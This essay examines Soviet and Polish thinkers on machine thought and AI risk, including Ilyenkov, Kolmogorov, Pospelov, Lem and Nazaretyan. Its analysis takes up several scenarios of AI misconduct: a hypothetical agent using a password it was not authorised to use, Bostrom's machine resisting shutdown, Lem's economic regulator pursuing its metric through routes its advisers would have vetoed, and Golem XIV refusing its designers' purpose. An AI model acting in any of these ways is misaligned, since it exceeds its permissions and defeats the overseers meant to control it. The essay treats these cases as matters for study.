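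Evald Ilyenkov, who had imagined thinking beings restarting the cosmos, gave the social argument its fullest form. Spivakov (2021), in *Intelligent Mold, Sprawled on the Rocks of Distant Planets*, connects that early cosmology with his later attacks on cybernetics. Ilyenkov defined thought, in a line that the Marxists Internet Archive's *Evald Ilyenkov Archive* places at the head of his works, as a component of "the real activity of social people". His case against machine thought, as Chukhrov (2020) presents it in *The philosophical disability of reason*, comes down to five steps:

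1. People think as part of what they do together, and each person acquires the ability from others.
2. The brain is an organ that people use in thinking. It does not think by itself, any more than a hand works by itself.
3. Thought develops by working through contradictions, whereas a computer has to remove a contradiction before it can go on.
4. A computer reproduces, at best, the operations of a brain or the rules of formal logic.
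5. A computer therefore does not think. To make one that did, engineers would have to create a whole civilisation of machines, independent of the human one.

The third step was a fair description of the computers Ilyenkov knew. It does not fit language models, which can produce two incompatible statements in the same conversation without stopping. Ilyenkov could reply that putting up with a contradiction is different from learning from it. A person who finds that two good rules conflict may come to see that both rest on a mistake, and he thought real thinking consists of such moments.

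The fourth step is harder to defend. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it is neither a copy of one brain nor cut off from society, though it does not live among those people or have needs that depend on them. The philosopher Arkady Ursul and his co-author had already turned the social argument into a defence of cybernetics. They reasoned that if society produces consciousness, a system able to model society could produce it too. This assumes that modelling a process reproduces its results, which is true of calculation but not of digestion, and the dispute is over whether it is true of thinking.

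Ilyenkov was also defending his profession. By the late 1970s, former engineers and physicists held many senior posts in Soviet philosophy. In 1974 one of them, Boris Ukraintsev, took over the institute where Ilyenkov worked and opened a section on the philosophy of cybernetics. Ilyenkov mocked him in a satire about a scholar who founds a new science by combining the study of dogs with the study of cinema. He objected to cybernetics as a replacement for philosophy, but he regarded AI research as an indispensable technical aid to thought.

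### Evidence from Zagorsk

Ilyenkov believed that a boarding school in Zagorsk, near Moscow, had demonstrated the first two steps. The psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov, building on the work of Ivan Sokolyansky, taught children there who could neither see nor hear. *Artificial Intelligence as a perennial issue in philosophy* (Ivashchuk, 2025) reconstructs the method from Ilyenkov's account. If adults do everything for a deaf-blind child, the child has no reason to act and becomes something like a plant. Meshcheryakov therefore broke the direct link between the child's needs and what satisfied them. A hungry child had to learn to eat as other people do, with a spoon, for example, and so began to take account of how others live. Ilyenkov thought that the children became thinking beings through such shared activities, and that their minds had therefore not simply developed out of their brains.

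One pupil, Alexander Suvorov, graduated from Moscow University and later defended a dissertation in psychology. A student once asked him how his mind could have developed, if knowledge comes through the senses and his were damaged. Chukhrov quotes him as answering that he and his classmates saw and heard "by the eyes of all our friends, all people, all humankind".

Critics attacked the experiment after Ilyenkov's death in 1979 (Mareeva 2024, *E. Ilyenkov and "Ilyenkov School"*). The best known was David Dubrovsky, a philosopher who had argued with Ilyenkov in print about the mind and the brain. He objected that the school's most famous pupils had not been deaf and blind from birth. Suvorov lost his sight at about three and his hearing at about nine, so he had used spoken language for years before his education at Zagorsk began. His career is impressive evidence of what good teaching can do,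 but it can't show that teaching created a mind where none had existed.

Even a perfect version of the experiment would not have settled whether machines can think. Every child at Zagorsk had a human brain, so we cannot tell from the results how much the brain contributed. And if people need society to learn to think, that does not mean a machine given the same upbringing would fail to learn.

### Lotman and Kolmogorov

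Yuri Lotman, a cultural historian who led the Tartu-Moscow school of semiotics, the study of signs, agreed with Ilyenkov that intelligence does not belong to an isolated individual. Unlike Ilyenkov, he liked the vocabulary of cybernetics and used it freely. In a 1977 article he suggested that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from culture, which he regarded as a collective consciousness. He thought even a single brain worked by dialogue. According to *Dialogical structure of the brain and the ternary system of the mind*, he and his colleagues often discussed how the two hemispheres use "languages" that cannot be fully translated into each other.

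Lotman's view is easier to reconcile with thinking machines than Ilyenkov's. If thought needs an exchange between two unlike languages, or needs culture, an engineer can try to supply these. Developers of language models have since tried to supply culture on an enormous scale.

Andrei Kolmogorov, who laid the foundations of modern probability theory, opposed Ilyenkov more directly. He set out his position in "Automata and Life", a lecture at Moscow State University in April 1961 that later appeared in a collection edited by Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis (1968), *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*. He proposed defining thought by what a system can do. If people could sensibly discuss problems of science or literature with a material system, they would have to accept that it thinks, whatever it was made of. He reached this view partly by considering space travel. Explorers might meet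 a highly organised being that looked like mould spread over rocks, and they would have to judge it by its behaviour alone.

Kolmogorov rejected two quick arguments that machines can't think. The first defined a machine as a mere human product, which settles the question by definition. The second appealed to mathematical logic, which shows that any sufficiently rich formal system contains meaningful questions that can't be answered within it. Kolmogorov replied that people can't answer every question either, so the same argument would show that they don't think.

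Kolmogorov was much less impressed by the machines of his own day. He described a program that composed music from a memory of some seventy songs. It took the last four notes it had written, found a place in the songs where the same four occurred, and copied the note that followed. If it matched seven notes, it would almost never find them in a second song and would copy the first one to the end, while matching only a couple would produce cacophony. He concluded that such programs imitate the surface of music, and that their makers still have no idea what distinguishes beings that want music from beings that do not.

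Language models also predict what comes next, but they have learned far more than where a sequence occurred before, and they can now discuss science and literature well enough to meet Kolmogorov's test. Ivashchuk accepts that they pass Alan Turing's similar test, which requires a machine to converse like a human being, but still denies that they think. Ilyenkov and Kolmogorov cannot refute each other because they used different criteria. Kolmogorov identified thought by what it achieves, so a language model would count as thinking, but Ilyenkov identified it by how it arises, and a language model lacks that history.

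They also disagreed about where purposes come from, which matters more for AI risk. In their foreword to the collection, Berg and his co-editors wrote that machines do intellectual work only because people build them for a purpose and write it into the program. They said this would hold even for machines that wrote their own programs or built improved copies of themselves. A few pages later, Kolmogorov called it too narrow to study only systems whose aims someone has set in advance. Living things came to act purposefully without anyone giving them a purpose, and he wanted cybernetics to explain how this happens and how aims change as a system evolves. He recommended a story by Lem about a machine that wants to control humanity.

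### What Soviet AI was for

American researchers of the period mostly modelled individuals choosing between options. Kirtchik argues that Soviet researchers concentrated on coordinating large organisations, partly because central planning worked so badly. The mathematician Dmitry Pospelov developed the leading programme, which he called situational management.

He started by criticizing the General Problem Solver, a program by the Americans Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It treated a problem as a maze, and at each junction it compared the available paths and took the one that seemed best. In a 1972 book, Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin objected that people facing a real problem seldom have a list of paths. They first have to work out what sort of situation they are in. The two men designed a machine called the giromat, a name from one of Lem's novels, which would build a model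 of its surroundings and then construct its own maze.

Situational management applied this to systems such as seaports, cities and corporations. Pospelov thought that such a system is often one of a kind, that some of its parts are people with free will, and that nobody can state its purpose precisely enough for a computer to optimise it. In a port, researchers would first study how experienced staff talk about their work and make decisions, as Pushkin had done with railway dispatchers. They would then build a language for the computer with terms for ships, cranes, the roles people play and typical events, such as a late train holding up a cargo. They would add rules for everyday rough reasoning, in which a berth is "very far" or "neither far nor close" instead of 740 metres away. The computer would describe the port's current state in this language, identify the type of situation, and propose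 to the manager the response that type calls for.

Because the computer reasons in terms taken from the staff, a manager may be able to see why it made a proposal. Pospelov had also recognised that people cannot write down everything they want from a complicated system, a problem that now worries alignment researchers. He therefore avoided building an optimiser for such systems. This approach took a great deal of labour, since someone had to describe each port or factory by hand. The programme included experiments in management, industry and medical diagnosis, but Kirtchik judges that it remained more speculative than its American counterparts.

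The programme's idea of intelligence was also too narrow. The official AI bodies left out Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who later became famous for their work on how machines learn from data. Members of the programme also did not count Kaissa, which became the world computer chess champion, as AI, because it searched through combinations instead of imitating a human player. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion, spent decades on Pioneer, a program that was supposed to think like a chess master, but never got it to play competitively. He proposed using its method to schedule repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy 15 and 25 years ahead.

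Germogen Pospelov built the field's institutions. He headed an AI council within the Academy's committee on systems analysis from 1973, and an AI section within its cybernetics council from 1974. In 1975 the main international AI conference met in Tbilisi, with 220 foreign scientists, more than 100 of them American. Plans for a joint laboratory faded after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By 1986 Pospelov counted about 250 Soviet AI specialists, while the United States probably had several thousand. He got a separate AI council in 1987, and a Soviet Association for AI followed in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

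### The network in Kyiv

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, had the largest plan. He wanted a computer network, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, that would collect information from enterprises throughout the Soviet Union and help planners manage the economy automatically. He promoted it from the 1960s, but it was never built in the form he intended.

Historians give mainly political reasons for the failure of Glushkov's proposed network. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters blames competition between self-interested institutions. A ministry that controlled its own figures had power over the planners, and a shared network would have reduced that power. The finance ministry opposed the proposal, and in 1970 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, declined to back the full version. Ministries built separate management systems for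 their industries, and these often could not exchange data. In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov was still trying to connect such systems in a project called Granite, which he described as a kind of distributed artificial intelligence.

So the plan to centralise information failed partly because the Soviet state was less centralised than it claimed to be. Other scientists doubted that the plan was desirable. Mikhail Tsetlin, a mathematician who had studied simple devices that learn, concluded with his colleagues that such devices often work together better through local coordination than under central command. Dmitry Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky explained this approach to general readers in 1984 in *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, a title that could also be read as a comment on the one-party state.

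### Whose purposes?

Someone who believes that machines do not think will naturally look for danger among the people who use them. Ilyenkov wrote in 1966 that the supposed problem of man and machine was really one "of the relationship between man and man", with machinery in between. According to the introduction to the English translation of his story, Dneprov wrote fiction to show the harm that discoveries can do in the hands of bad or irresponsible people.

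This view has attracted new interest. Mareeva, writing for the centenary of Ilyenkov's birth in 2024, describes a school of his followers that has held regular conferences for more than twenty years, and remarks that even people who work on AI now appeal to him. Ivashchuk's 2025 article goes furthest in applying his ideas to current technology. She argues that a neural network cannot think because it is not alive and so never has to overcome its own natural selfishness to make room for others. She also cites research showing that models deteriorate when they train on their own output, and takes this as a sign that they depend on human thought. But that research shows what training data models need, not whether they think. In her view AI, like any machine, can become a tool for monopolising social power.

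This view rests on an argument that Soviet writers seldom spelled out. Only a thinking being has purposes of its own, and a machine doesn't think, so any purpose it serves must be someone else's. If the machine does harm, we should look for that person. But a machine can pursue a result without thinking in Ilyenkov's sense. Bostrom's hypothetical machine for calculating pi, for example, could resist being switched off without having had a childhood or an inner life.

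Ilyenkov imagined something similar in his satire "The Mystery of the Black Box" (1968), in which engineers build machines that can improve themselves without limit. One of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear everything on Earth. Space has no sound, so the ear has nothing more to hear, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines deal with this by creating a Black Box that swallows all contradictions. They then cut off their inventor's head for thinking too much and replace it with a memory device. Ilyenkov meant to ridicule people who value efficiency above thought, but the outcome, which nobody in the story wanted, came from an instruction that the machines kept following after it had lost its purpose.

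The agents of 2026 make it harder to look only at the user. They browse the web, send emails and spend money, and they choose most of the steps themselves. Suppose a company gives two agents the same job, and each finds that it could finish sooner by using a password that nobody has allowed it to use. One uses the password and the other stops to ask. The company wanted the same thing from both, so anyone who examined only the company's purposes would miss the difference. A follower of Ilyenkov could answer that people chose how to train both agents. That is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it doesn't help anyone predict which agent will use the password.

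Denying that machines think may have made it easier to trust them with power. Kirtchik observes that in Dmitry Pospelov's scheme the machine would eventually take control where people could no longer cope with the complexity. This looks like a technical convenience if a computer is only a tool, but if it can pursue a badly stated goal, it would be taking control where people are least able to notice that something has gone wrong.

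Ivashchuk's worry still applies, because it does not depend on whether machines think. She writes that the question to ask about AI is how to avoid domination altogether, not how humans can keep the upper hand over machines. Solving the alignment problem would not address this worry, because an agent that never exceeded its permissions or misunderstood an order would be an even better instrument for a ministry or company that wanted everyone else's information while keeping its own secret.

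## Stanisław Lem on technology that nobody steers

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Stanisław Lem doubted that people had ever been firmly in control of what they built. Soviet scientists who denied that machines could think had more confidence in human control, since they assumed that people would supply the machines' purposes. Lem compared technology to the evolution of species, because people carry it forward without directing the whole. He thought humanity had started this second evolution unintentionally, whereas the cosmists had wanted humanity to take over evolution from nature.

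Lem (1921–2006) trained as a doctor. In *Between an Animal and a Machine*, Majewski (2018) quotes his recollection of learning English by reading Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary. The title of Lem's own book, *Summa Technologiae*, plays on the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas. He later complained that the book "sank without a trace", and no English translation appeared until 2013, so it had little chance to influence the early debate on AI risk.

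### Two evolutions

Lem defined technologies as means of reaching the goals a society sets itself, and also goals "that no one has identified at the outset". Most of his argument is about the unidentified goals. The physicists who discovered atomic energy did not set out to make it possible to destroy life on Earth. People looking for the philosopher's stone invented porcelain. In his largest example, farming, people moved from gathering plants to growing them over so many generations that each generation found its technology as natural as the sunrise. No "Einstein of the Stone Age" thought of farming and persuaded everyone else to adopt it, and nobody chose what settled life would do to habits and morals.

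Lem compared the evolution of technology with that of species. A new kind of machine, like a new species, starts out small, weak and similar to something older. The first car resembled a coach without its horses, and the first aeroplane could barely leave the ground. If the new kind survives, it spreads into specialised forms, as the car gave rise to the bus, the tank and the fire engine. The members of a threatened line may grow enormous shortly before it dies out, and Lem compared the last zeppelins of the 1930s to the largest dinosaurs. Fashion acts like sexual selection, adding features such as chrome trim that don't help a car run, just as a peacock's tail doesn't help it fly.

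The comparison with biological evolution has limits, because an engineer can look ahead and can take a wheel from one machine and an engine from another, while a bird cannot borrow a fish's gills. Lem accepted that people have some control over technology. He wrote that money can speed it up, but only so far. His example was the Americans, who were spending $20 billion to reach the Moon around 1969 and could not have got there in six months with ten times as much. He also thought that conscious purpose counts for more as knowledge grows, so that surprises become rarer, though the remaining ones could be almost apocalyptic. He believed that the "preregulation era", in which nobody steered technology, was ending, and he hoped that people would begin to steer it.

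### Values that change with the tools

Lem thought that technology forms the opinions by which people judge it. He therefore said that the common view, that technology is neutral and credit or blame belongs to whoever uses it, would do only as a brief introduction. He argued that how we judge an act depends first of all on whether it can be undone. If doctors could bring back the dead, killing would still be wrong, but it would no longer be a crime, much as a slap in anger is not one. Fedorov wanted to resurrect the dead to fulfill a moral obligation, but Lem's example suggests that being able to do so would have changed the morality that created the obligation.

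This complicates alignment, because a system that people live with for decades will change what they intend it to do, and it may then serve the new intentions perfectly. By the standards of that later time, nothing would have gone wrong, even if the people who first switched the system on would have been horrified.

Lem went further and concluded that no moral standard holds across history. He observed that we are fairly close to the Sumerians but that the morality of Stone Age people would terrify us. His conclusion doesn't follow, because beliefs about disease have changed just as much, and many of the old ones were false. But his observation is enough to support the worry about alignment, which requires only that people cannot count on their descendants to share their standards.

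### Growing an intelligence

Lem's word "intellectronics", from "intellect" and "electronics", means the engineering of intelligence. He thought civilisation would need it because science was growing exponentially and would run out of scientists. He expected this growth to start slowing within thirty to seventy years. Adding artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number could not grow for ever either. He thought a real solution would require machines that think better than people.

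He called such a machine an intelligence amplifier, an idea he credited to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It would do for thought what a crane does for muscle. Since industrial machines can be a hundred times as strong as a worker, Lem imagined an amplifier with an intelligence quotient of 10,000. The figure cannot be taken literally. IQ scores rank people against one another, usually with 15 points to a standard deviation, so 10,000 would lie

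(10,000 − 100) ÷ 15 = 660

standard deviations above the average, while the highest scores Lem mentions lie about six above it.

His reasons for thinking that engineers would have to grow this machine run as follows:

1. An engineer who writes the machine's program in advance also sets the limits of its intelligence.
2. A machine cleverer than its designer therefore cannot come from a plan that the designer has fully worked out.
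3. Nature made brains without any plan, and people use them without knowing how they work. Someone who jumps over a ditch solves a problem in mechanics that they could not write down.
4. Engineers could therefore create conditions in which a suitable system forms, and judge it by its results.

The result would be a black box, the cyberneticists' term for a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Lem's example was a tank of ciliates (single-celled organisms) that had swallowed powdered iron with their food. A magnet outside the tank could influence their movements, so the magnet provided the input and the movements were the output. The system worked although nobody could have drawn a diagram of a single ciliate.

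The first step in the argument is the weakest, since chess programs written line by line can beat the people who wrote them. A better reason for growing machines is that people cannot write down the rules for most of what they do well, such as recognising a face.

Lem looked for suitable materials in chemistry and living cells, and admitted he didn't know how to shorten the billions of years evolution had taken. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, uses ordinary electronics but otherwise follows his approach. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the answers are good. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits him with seeing that evolved designs would beat those based on rules. Konior, in *Existential Technologies*, makes a similar connection through Lem's "gnostic machine", a device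 that would produce scientific theories too complex for people to derive. Her main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which gives biologists usable answers without a causal explanation.

Lem gave two incompatible accounts of why nobody would understand the black box. He first wrote that its builders could find out how it works but would not need to, and some pages later that no one "can know it". If the first account is right, ignorance is a choice, and researchers who now trace the computations inside neural networks are reversing it with some effort. If the second is right, their work can never fully succeed.

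### Government by black box

Lem applied his idea to the economy. The management theorist Stafford Beer had proposed a steel mill with an artificial brain that would keep the business in balance as a body keeps its temperature, while the owners decided all questions of principle. Lem replied that the brain would make moral decisions anyway, whenever efficiency called for dismissals or lower pay. If several companies had such brains, one might do its job so well that it bankrupted all its competitors and wrecked the national economy. If it needed a manager's approval before every serious step, it would no longer be regulating itself.

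Lem imagined putting a larger black box in charge of the smaller ones and telling it to respect labour law and keep living standards high. This regulator predicts that the population will outgrow the economy. It learns of a harmless chemical that reduces fertility and plans to add it to the drinking water. Its program requires it to publish such plans, and its human advisers stop this one. The regulator still has its target, so it keeps looking for other ways to meet it.

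The regulator then finds that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. The medicine alters a gene, but the change has no effect unless it is combined with a change to another gene, caused by a drug that men take for baldness. The regulator has no data on genes. It reports the correlation accurately, and the advisers test the medicine on animals that have not been given the baldness drug. The tests show no effect on fertility, and the regulator promotes the medicine by every means it has.

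Some invented numbers show how easily people could miss this. Suppose a couple has fewer children only if the woman carries the first altered gene and the man carries the second. If 20% of women and 20% of men carry them, the share of couples affected is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If 60% of each carry them, it is

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

The number of carriers has tripled and the effect has grown ninefold, but a trial of the tooth medicine alone would still not detect it.

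The machine in the story hides nothing, and the advisers can veto its plans and test the medicine before allowing it. These safeguards all work as intended, but the country still gets the result the advisers vetoed. Alignment researchers would recognise a system that pursues the metric it was given rather than what people meant by it, and Czech researchers have since studied a related loss of control called gradual disempowerment. Lem also argued that advisers who rarely use their veto will miss the indirect measures, while advisers who use it all the time will prevent any regulation. He supposed that a century of such regulation might bring prosperity but also leave every sixth child with a short tail, or make the population duller because clever people are harder to regulate.

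Lem gave further reasons against handing government to a machine. The machine can choose only among the states that a society's existing rules allow, so if some of those rules can't be changed, it may have to keep order by force. It also works best when each person knows only what their own task requires, but people want to know about the society they live in. A society's goals also change over time, so the machine's goals might match those of the people who installed it but conflict with those of their grandchildren.

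Lem therefore recommended using such machines only as models, on which researchers could study a society before anyone acted, with the decision "always" left to humans. His own example suggests that this is not enough, because people who must act on advice they cannot check have no real control over the decision. The advisers had the final say, and they approved the medicine because they could not check what the machine had found.

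In the same chapter Lem dismissed the idea of a revolt by thinking machines as an old myth about Satan retold in technical terms. His regulator is consistent with this view, since it never revolts. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine is dangerous because it understands that people can switch it off, whereas Lem's regulator gets round its overseers without understanding what they want or even what it is doing. Much less capable machines could therefore pose this kind of danger.

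### Golem XIV

Lem's best-known account of a superior machine, *Golem XIV* (1981), consists of two lectures by a computer, with a foreword and an afterword by fictional scientists. As Owczarek (2019) retells the story in *Rozum wyzwolony* ("Reason Liberated"), the American military builds one computer after another to get the ultimate strategist. Golem stands for "General Operator, Longrange, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodelling". An earlier model had commanded NATO's global manoeuvres, but Golem XIV refuses to serve. The last of these machines, Honest Annie, completes its education and cuts itself off from the world.

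Golem stays for a while and talks to people. Wojewoda (2025) writes in *Projekt Golem XXV* that it chooses its listeners by estimating their intelligence as they speak, and that mostly politicians and commanders have to leave the room. It tells those who remain that evolution is a careless builder and that human beings should give up their natural form if they want to keep growing in reason. Then it disappears. Piekutowski (2021), in *Przyszłość przeszłości* ("The Future Past"), points out that the revolt does people no physical harm and that the threats come from humans, who talk of dismantling the computer.

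Golem seems to illustrate the orthogonality thesis well, since it is far more intelligent than its builders but does not share their goals. It wants only knowledge. It has no feelings and no fixed personality, though it can adopt one for a conversation, and Wojewoda notes that it imitates sympathy without having any. It is also an alignment failure in the strict sense, because it does not do what its designers intended. In Lem's account, a machine can be completely misaligned without hurting anyone, whereas discussions of AI risk often treat misalignment and harm as the same thing.

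But Piekutowski counts three machines, including Golem and one called Supermaster, that lost interest in war and turned from strategists into thinkers. One of the fictional scientists explains that the highest reason cannot be the lowest slave. If this is a law about minds, then sufficient intelligence rules out some goals, such as winning wars on other people's behalf, and the orthogonality thesis is false. Golem's case alone is consistent with the thesis, but three such cases suggest that Lem, or at least his narrator, did not believe it.

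Golem only partly fits the instrumental convergence thesis. Owczarek describes a mind that is always looking for better physical systems to inhabit and that depends on an outside supply of energy for most of the book. Yet Golem never takes resources from people. This is odd, because extra hardware should help a machine that seeks knowledge just as it would help one that calculates decimals of pi.

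Lem removed the motive by inventing new physics. Honest Annie can release energy by thinking, and by the end Golem no longer needs an outside supply either, so neither machine has to take anything from anyone. The novel does not refute the thesis, because real computers need electricity, chips and land that other people also want. But it does show that a machine has this reason to seize things only if someone else holds what it needs, a condition that is easy to overlook.

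Golem's peaceful lectures can also be read more suspiciously. As long as people control its electricity and can take it apart, Golem may be peaceful only because it would probably lose a conflict with them, as with Bostrom's pi-calculating machine.

### How scholars read Lem now

Owczarek reads Golem as an example of the technological singularity, the point after which people can no longer predict events because progress is driven by machines more intelligent than people. The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, a year after Lem's *Summa*. He argued that because building machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could build a better one, which could then do the same. In the novel these steps become a hierarchy, with people at the bottom, Golem above them and Honest Annie above Golem. Owczarek concludes that humanity must either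 submit to the machines and decline, or remake itself and try to keep up. Owczarek leaves out the option of not building them, which the people in the story may have taken, since Honest Annie is their last attempt.

Wojewoda is reassured by Golem's indifference to power and argues that we should fear people who use AI against other people. His example is employers, at universities as well as companies, who use it to pressure their staff into doing more work. That danger is real, but Golem's indifference to power doesn't show that it is the only one, because Lem's economic regulator was dangerous without any interest in power.

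Bogna Konior has done the most to bring Lem into current English-language discussion. In her chapter for the collection *Imagining AI*, Konior (2023) objects to the habit of searching other cultures for a gentler ethics that might redeem "Western AI". She says people seldom look to Eastern Europe for such an ethics because it doesn't seem foreign enough, and that they wouldn't find one in the *Summa* anyway, because Lem set out to look at technology with detachment. She prefers to treat him as a theorist of technology whose claims apply everywhere.

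In her later essay, Konior builds a theory on Lem's remark that humans have not yet grown, only their capacity for good and evil. She calls technologies such as medicines and weapons functional because people use them mainly to help or harm one another. Existential technologies change what people are. Her clearest example is language, which altered memory, thought and the sense of self. She expects more such changes from machines that produce knowledge without human understanding, and from tools that alter bodies and reproduction. But she concedes that it may take millennia to tell which kind a technology is. Though useful to historians, the distinction therefore gives almost no help to anyone deciding whether to build something.

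She also sets Lem against MacAskill's longtermism, which in her view assumes that people today can tell good technological outcomes from bad ones and choose between them. As an example of unintended consequences, she cites Max Weber's account of Protestants who saved money because they rejected luxury, and so helped to create consumer capitalism. Her criticism is somewhat unfair to MacAskill, whose long reflection is meant to guard against such mistakes. Lem's point would still be a problem for him, because the tools people used to reflect would be changing their values at the same time.

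Majewski's reading of Lem is more hopeful. He sees the *Summa* as a utopian project in which humanity replaces haphazard biological evolution with planned control of its own body and mind, and he argues that the project assumes that people are rational. The text supports both readings, since Lem wanted civilisation to be able to choose its own path but saw little sign that it ever had. Majewski's criticism seems the more damaging, because Lem's own advisers approved the wrong medicine even though they were careful and did their best.

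### Stories as evidence

All this rests on an analogy with evolution, an imaginary government and a novel, and none of these is evidence of how real machines will behave. Lem would have agreed that the novel is not. Piekutowski quotes him complaining that science fiction neglects realistic forecasting, and saying that a work has either artistic value or value as a forecast. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles notes that Lem kept art and forecasting separate in practice, since ideas he scorned in the *Summa* as ungrounded speculation return as satire in his comic story collection *The Cyberiad*.

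One defence of Lem appeals to his record of prediction. Polak and Krzanowski (2022), in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, judge his picture of information societies remarkably accurate and better than that of most scientific experts. The *Summa* also described virtual reality decades before it was on sale. But Lem wrote that nobody intended to replace people with machines throughout civilisation, and some AI companies now openly aim to build systems that could do most human work. He would not have been surprised to be wrong, since he began the book with failed forecasts, including the physicist P. M. S. Blackett's belief in 1948 that nuclear weapons would stay small because no target would be worth a larger one. Kozera (2021) cites Lem's reasons for distrusting predictions to explain why Bostrom hedges his own so heavily.

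It is better to treat the stories as arguments. The critic Dariusz Brzostek, whom Piekutowski cites, calls *Golem XIV* a "non-novel" in which the plot is a pretext for philosophy. A consistent story can refute a claim that something must happen, but it cannot show that anything is likely. *Golem XIV* therefore counts against the claim that a superior machine is bound to seize power, but does not show how likely this is. The same rule applies to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which is also invented.

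Stories can also suggest what to look for. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, recommend *The Cyberiad* for the questions that developers forget to ask when they let AI systems control people's lives. Researchers could test a real system for one such question, raised by the tale of the tooth medicine. They could give the system a target, forbid the obvious route and see whether it finds another route that they would also have forbidden if they had understood it.

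## The claim that restraint must grow with technical power

Lem doubted that anyone steers technology. Akop Nazaretyan, a psychologist at the Institute of Oriental Studies in Moscow, agreed that people seldom foresee what their tools will do, but he thought that societies that lack restraint destroy themselves with their own technology. In his view, the survivors are those whose customs, laws and morals have kept up with their weapons and industries. He called this the law of techno-humanitarian balance.

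### The formula

Nazaretyan (2009), in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, stated the law as follows: the greater the power of a society's technologies of production and war, "the more advanced behavior-restraint is required to enable the self-preservation of society". He also wrote it as an equation:

Sᵢ = f₁(R) ÷ f₂(T)

Sᵢ is internal stability, a society's ability to avoid catastrophes of its own making. R is the quality of its cultural restraints, and T is the power of its technology. R has at least three parts: the complexity of social organisation, of the culture's stock of information, and of the average person's thinking. A second equation, Sₑ = g(T…), shows that external stability, the ability to withstand droughts or invaders, rises with technology. A society with powerful technology is therefore less vulnerable to the weather but more vulnerable to its own moods and foolish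 leaders.

Nazaretyan was still working on the functions f₁ and f₂ in 2009, and he repeated the equation in 2017 without specifying them. The choice of functions can determine whether stability rises or falls. Suppose technology doubles in power while restraint improves by half. If both functions leave their inputs unchanged, stability falls to 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of its old level. If f₁ instead squares R, stability rises to 2.25 ÷ 2 = 1.125 times its old level. The equation shows the direction of each factor's effect, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular society is in danger.

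He did explain why restraint tends to lag behind technical power. New power brings easy victories, which produce euphoria, a sense of impunity and a wish for "small victorious wars". Strong emotion also simplifies people's thinking, so R falls when it needs to rise.

### Six recoveries and a count of the dead

Nazaretyan's most vivid case is a tribe of mountain Khmer hunters who acquired American carbines during the Vietnam War. In his 2009 account, they wiped out the game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains and disappeared. He retold the story in *The Educational Potential of Synergetrics* (Nazaretyan, 2014), where he mentioned the loss of the game and of their homes but not the mutual killing. He did not separate the effect of the carbines from that of the surrounding war in either version.

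His larger cases are six past crises that each ended in a new way of life, and a seventh still under way. Late Stone Age hunters with spears and bows killed far more than they could eat. The big animals disappeared, the human population fell, and some tribes took up farming. Later, iron weapons let rulers arm every man instead of a small professional force. Battles became so bloody that they threatened the most advanced states, until universal ideas of good and evil emerged in the age of Socrates, Buddha and Confucius. Conquerors changed too, as when Cyrus of Persia took Babylon in 539 BC and announced that he had come to protect its people and gods from their own bad king.

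Some of Nazaretyan's details are doubtful. He wrote that the Thirty Years' War killed 80–90% of the adult men of Central Europe, but historians usually estimate that the German lands lost 15–35% of their population.

To test the law he calculated a "bloodshed ratio". For each century he added up deliberate killings and divided them by the sum of the world's population at the century's beginning, middle and end. If restraint has kept pace, the ratio should not have risen as weapons improved. For war deaths alone, taking the middle of his range for the twentieth century, his figures give

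20th century: 110 million ÷ 10.1 billion ≈ 1.1%

19th century: 35 million ÷ 3 billion ≈ 1.2%

The difference is too small to be meaningful with data this rough. In a later article, *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) cited Chinese historians who put the deaths from the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion at 60 to 100 million. That would raise the nineteenth-century figure to at least 2%, so the size of the fall depends mostly on how one counts the deaths in a single Chinese civil war. His comparison with the distant past is stronger. He cited research that found murder to be a leading cause of death in small tribal societies, and estimated that violence has fallen by orders of magnitude since the Stone Age. From 2000 to 2010, violence of all kinds killed about 500,000 people a year, or roughly 7 in every 100,000.

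Even a real decline would not show that people are safer, because the ratio counts only deaths that have happened. A world with thousands of nuclear warheads and no war would have a very low ratio until someone used them. The law is also close to circular. Nobody has measured restraint independently of survival, so we can only infer whether a society had enough restraint from whether it survived. Nazaretyan knew that his law was still a hypothesis and wanted to derive consequences that could prove it wrong, but he needed a separate measure of restraint to do so.

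### From societies to machines

In *Середина XXI века* ("The Middle of the 21st Century", 2013), Nazaretyan applied the law to artificial minds. He thought that people who fear hostile AI wrongly contrast natural minds with artificial ones, and intelligence with morality.

He answered the first by arguing that an adult's mind is already artificial, since language and culture shape even simple sensations, so moving it to a different material would change less than people imagine. He answered the second by citing Socrates and Confucius, who held that intelligence and morality are not separate. He claimed that history had confirmed this, because minds whose power outgrew their self-restraint had repeatedly destroyed themselves. In his view, intelligence as we know it retains the memory of those disasters, and he saw no reason why it should lose that memory on leaving the brain. He thought a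 war between humans and cyborgs made good cinema but was implausible, because a mind with enormous power and weak restraint would not be viable.

Nazaretyan extended this claim to the whole universe. He supposed that many planets produce technological civilisations and that only those able to control their aggression last long enough to spread among the stars. By this reasoning, any superhuman mind that survived would have to be largely non-violent.

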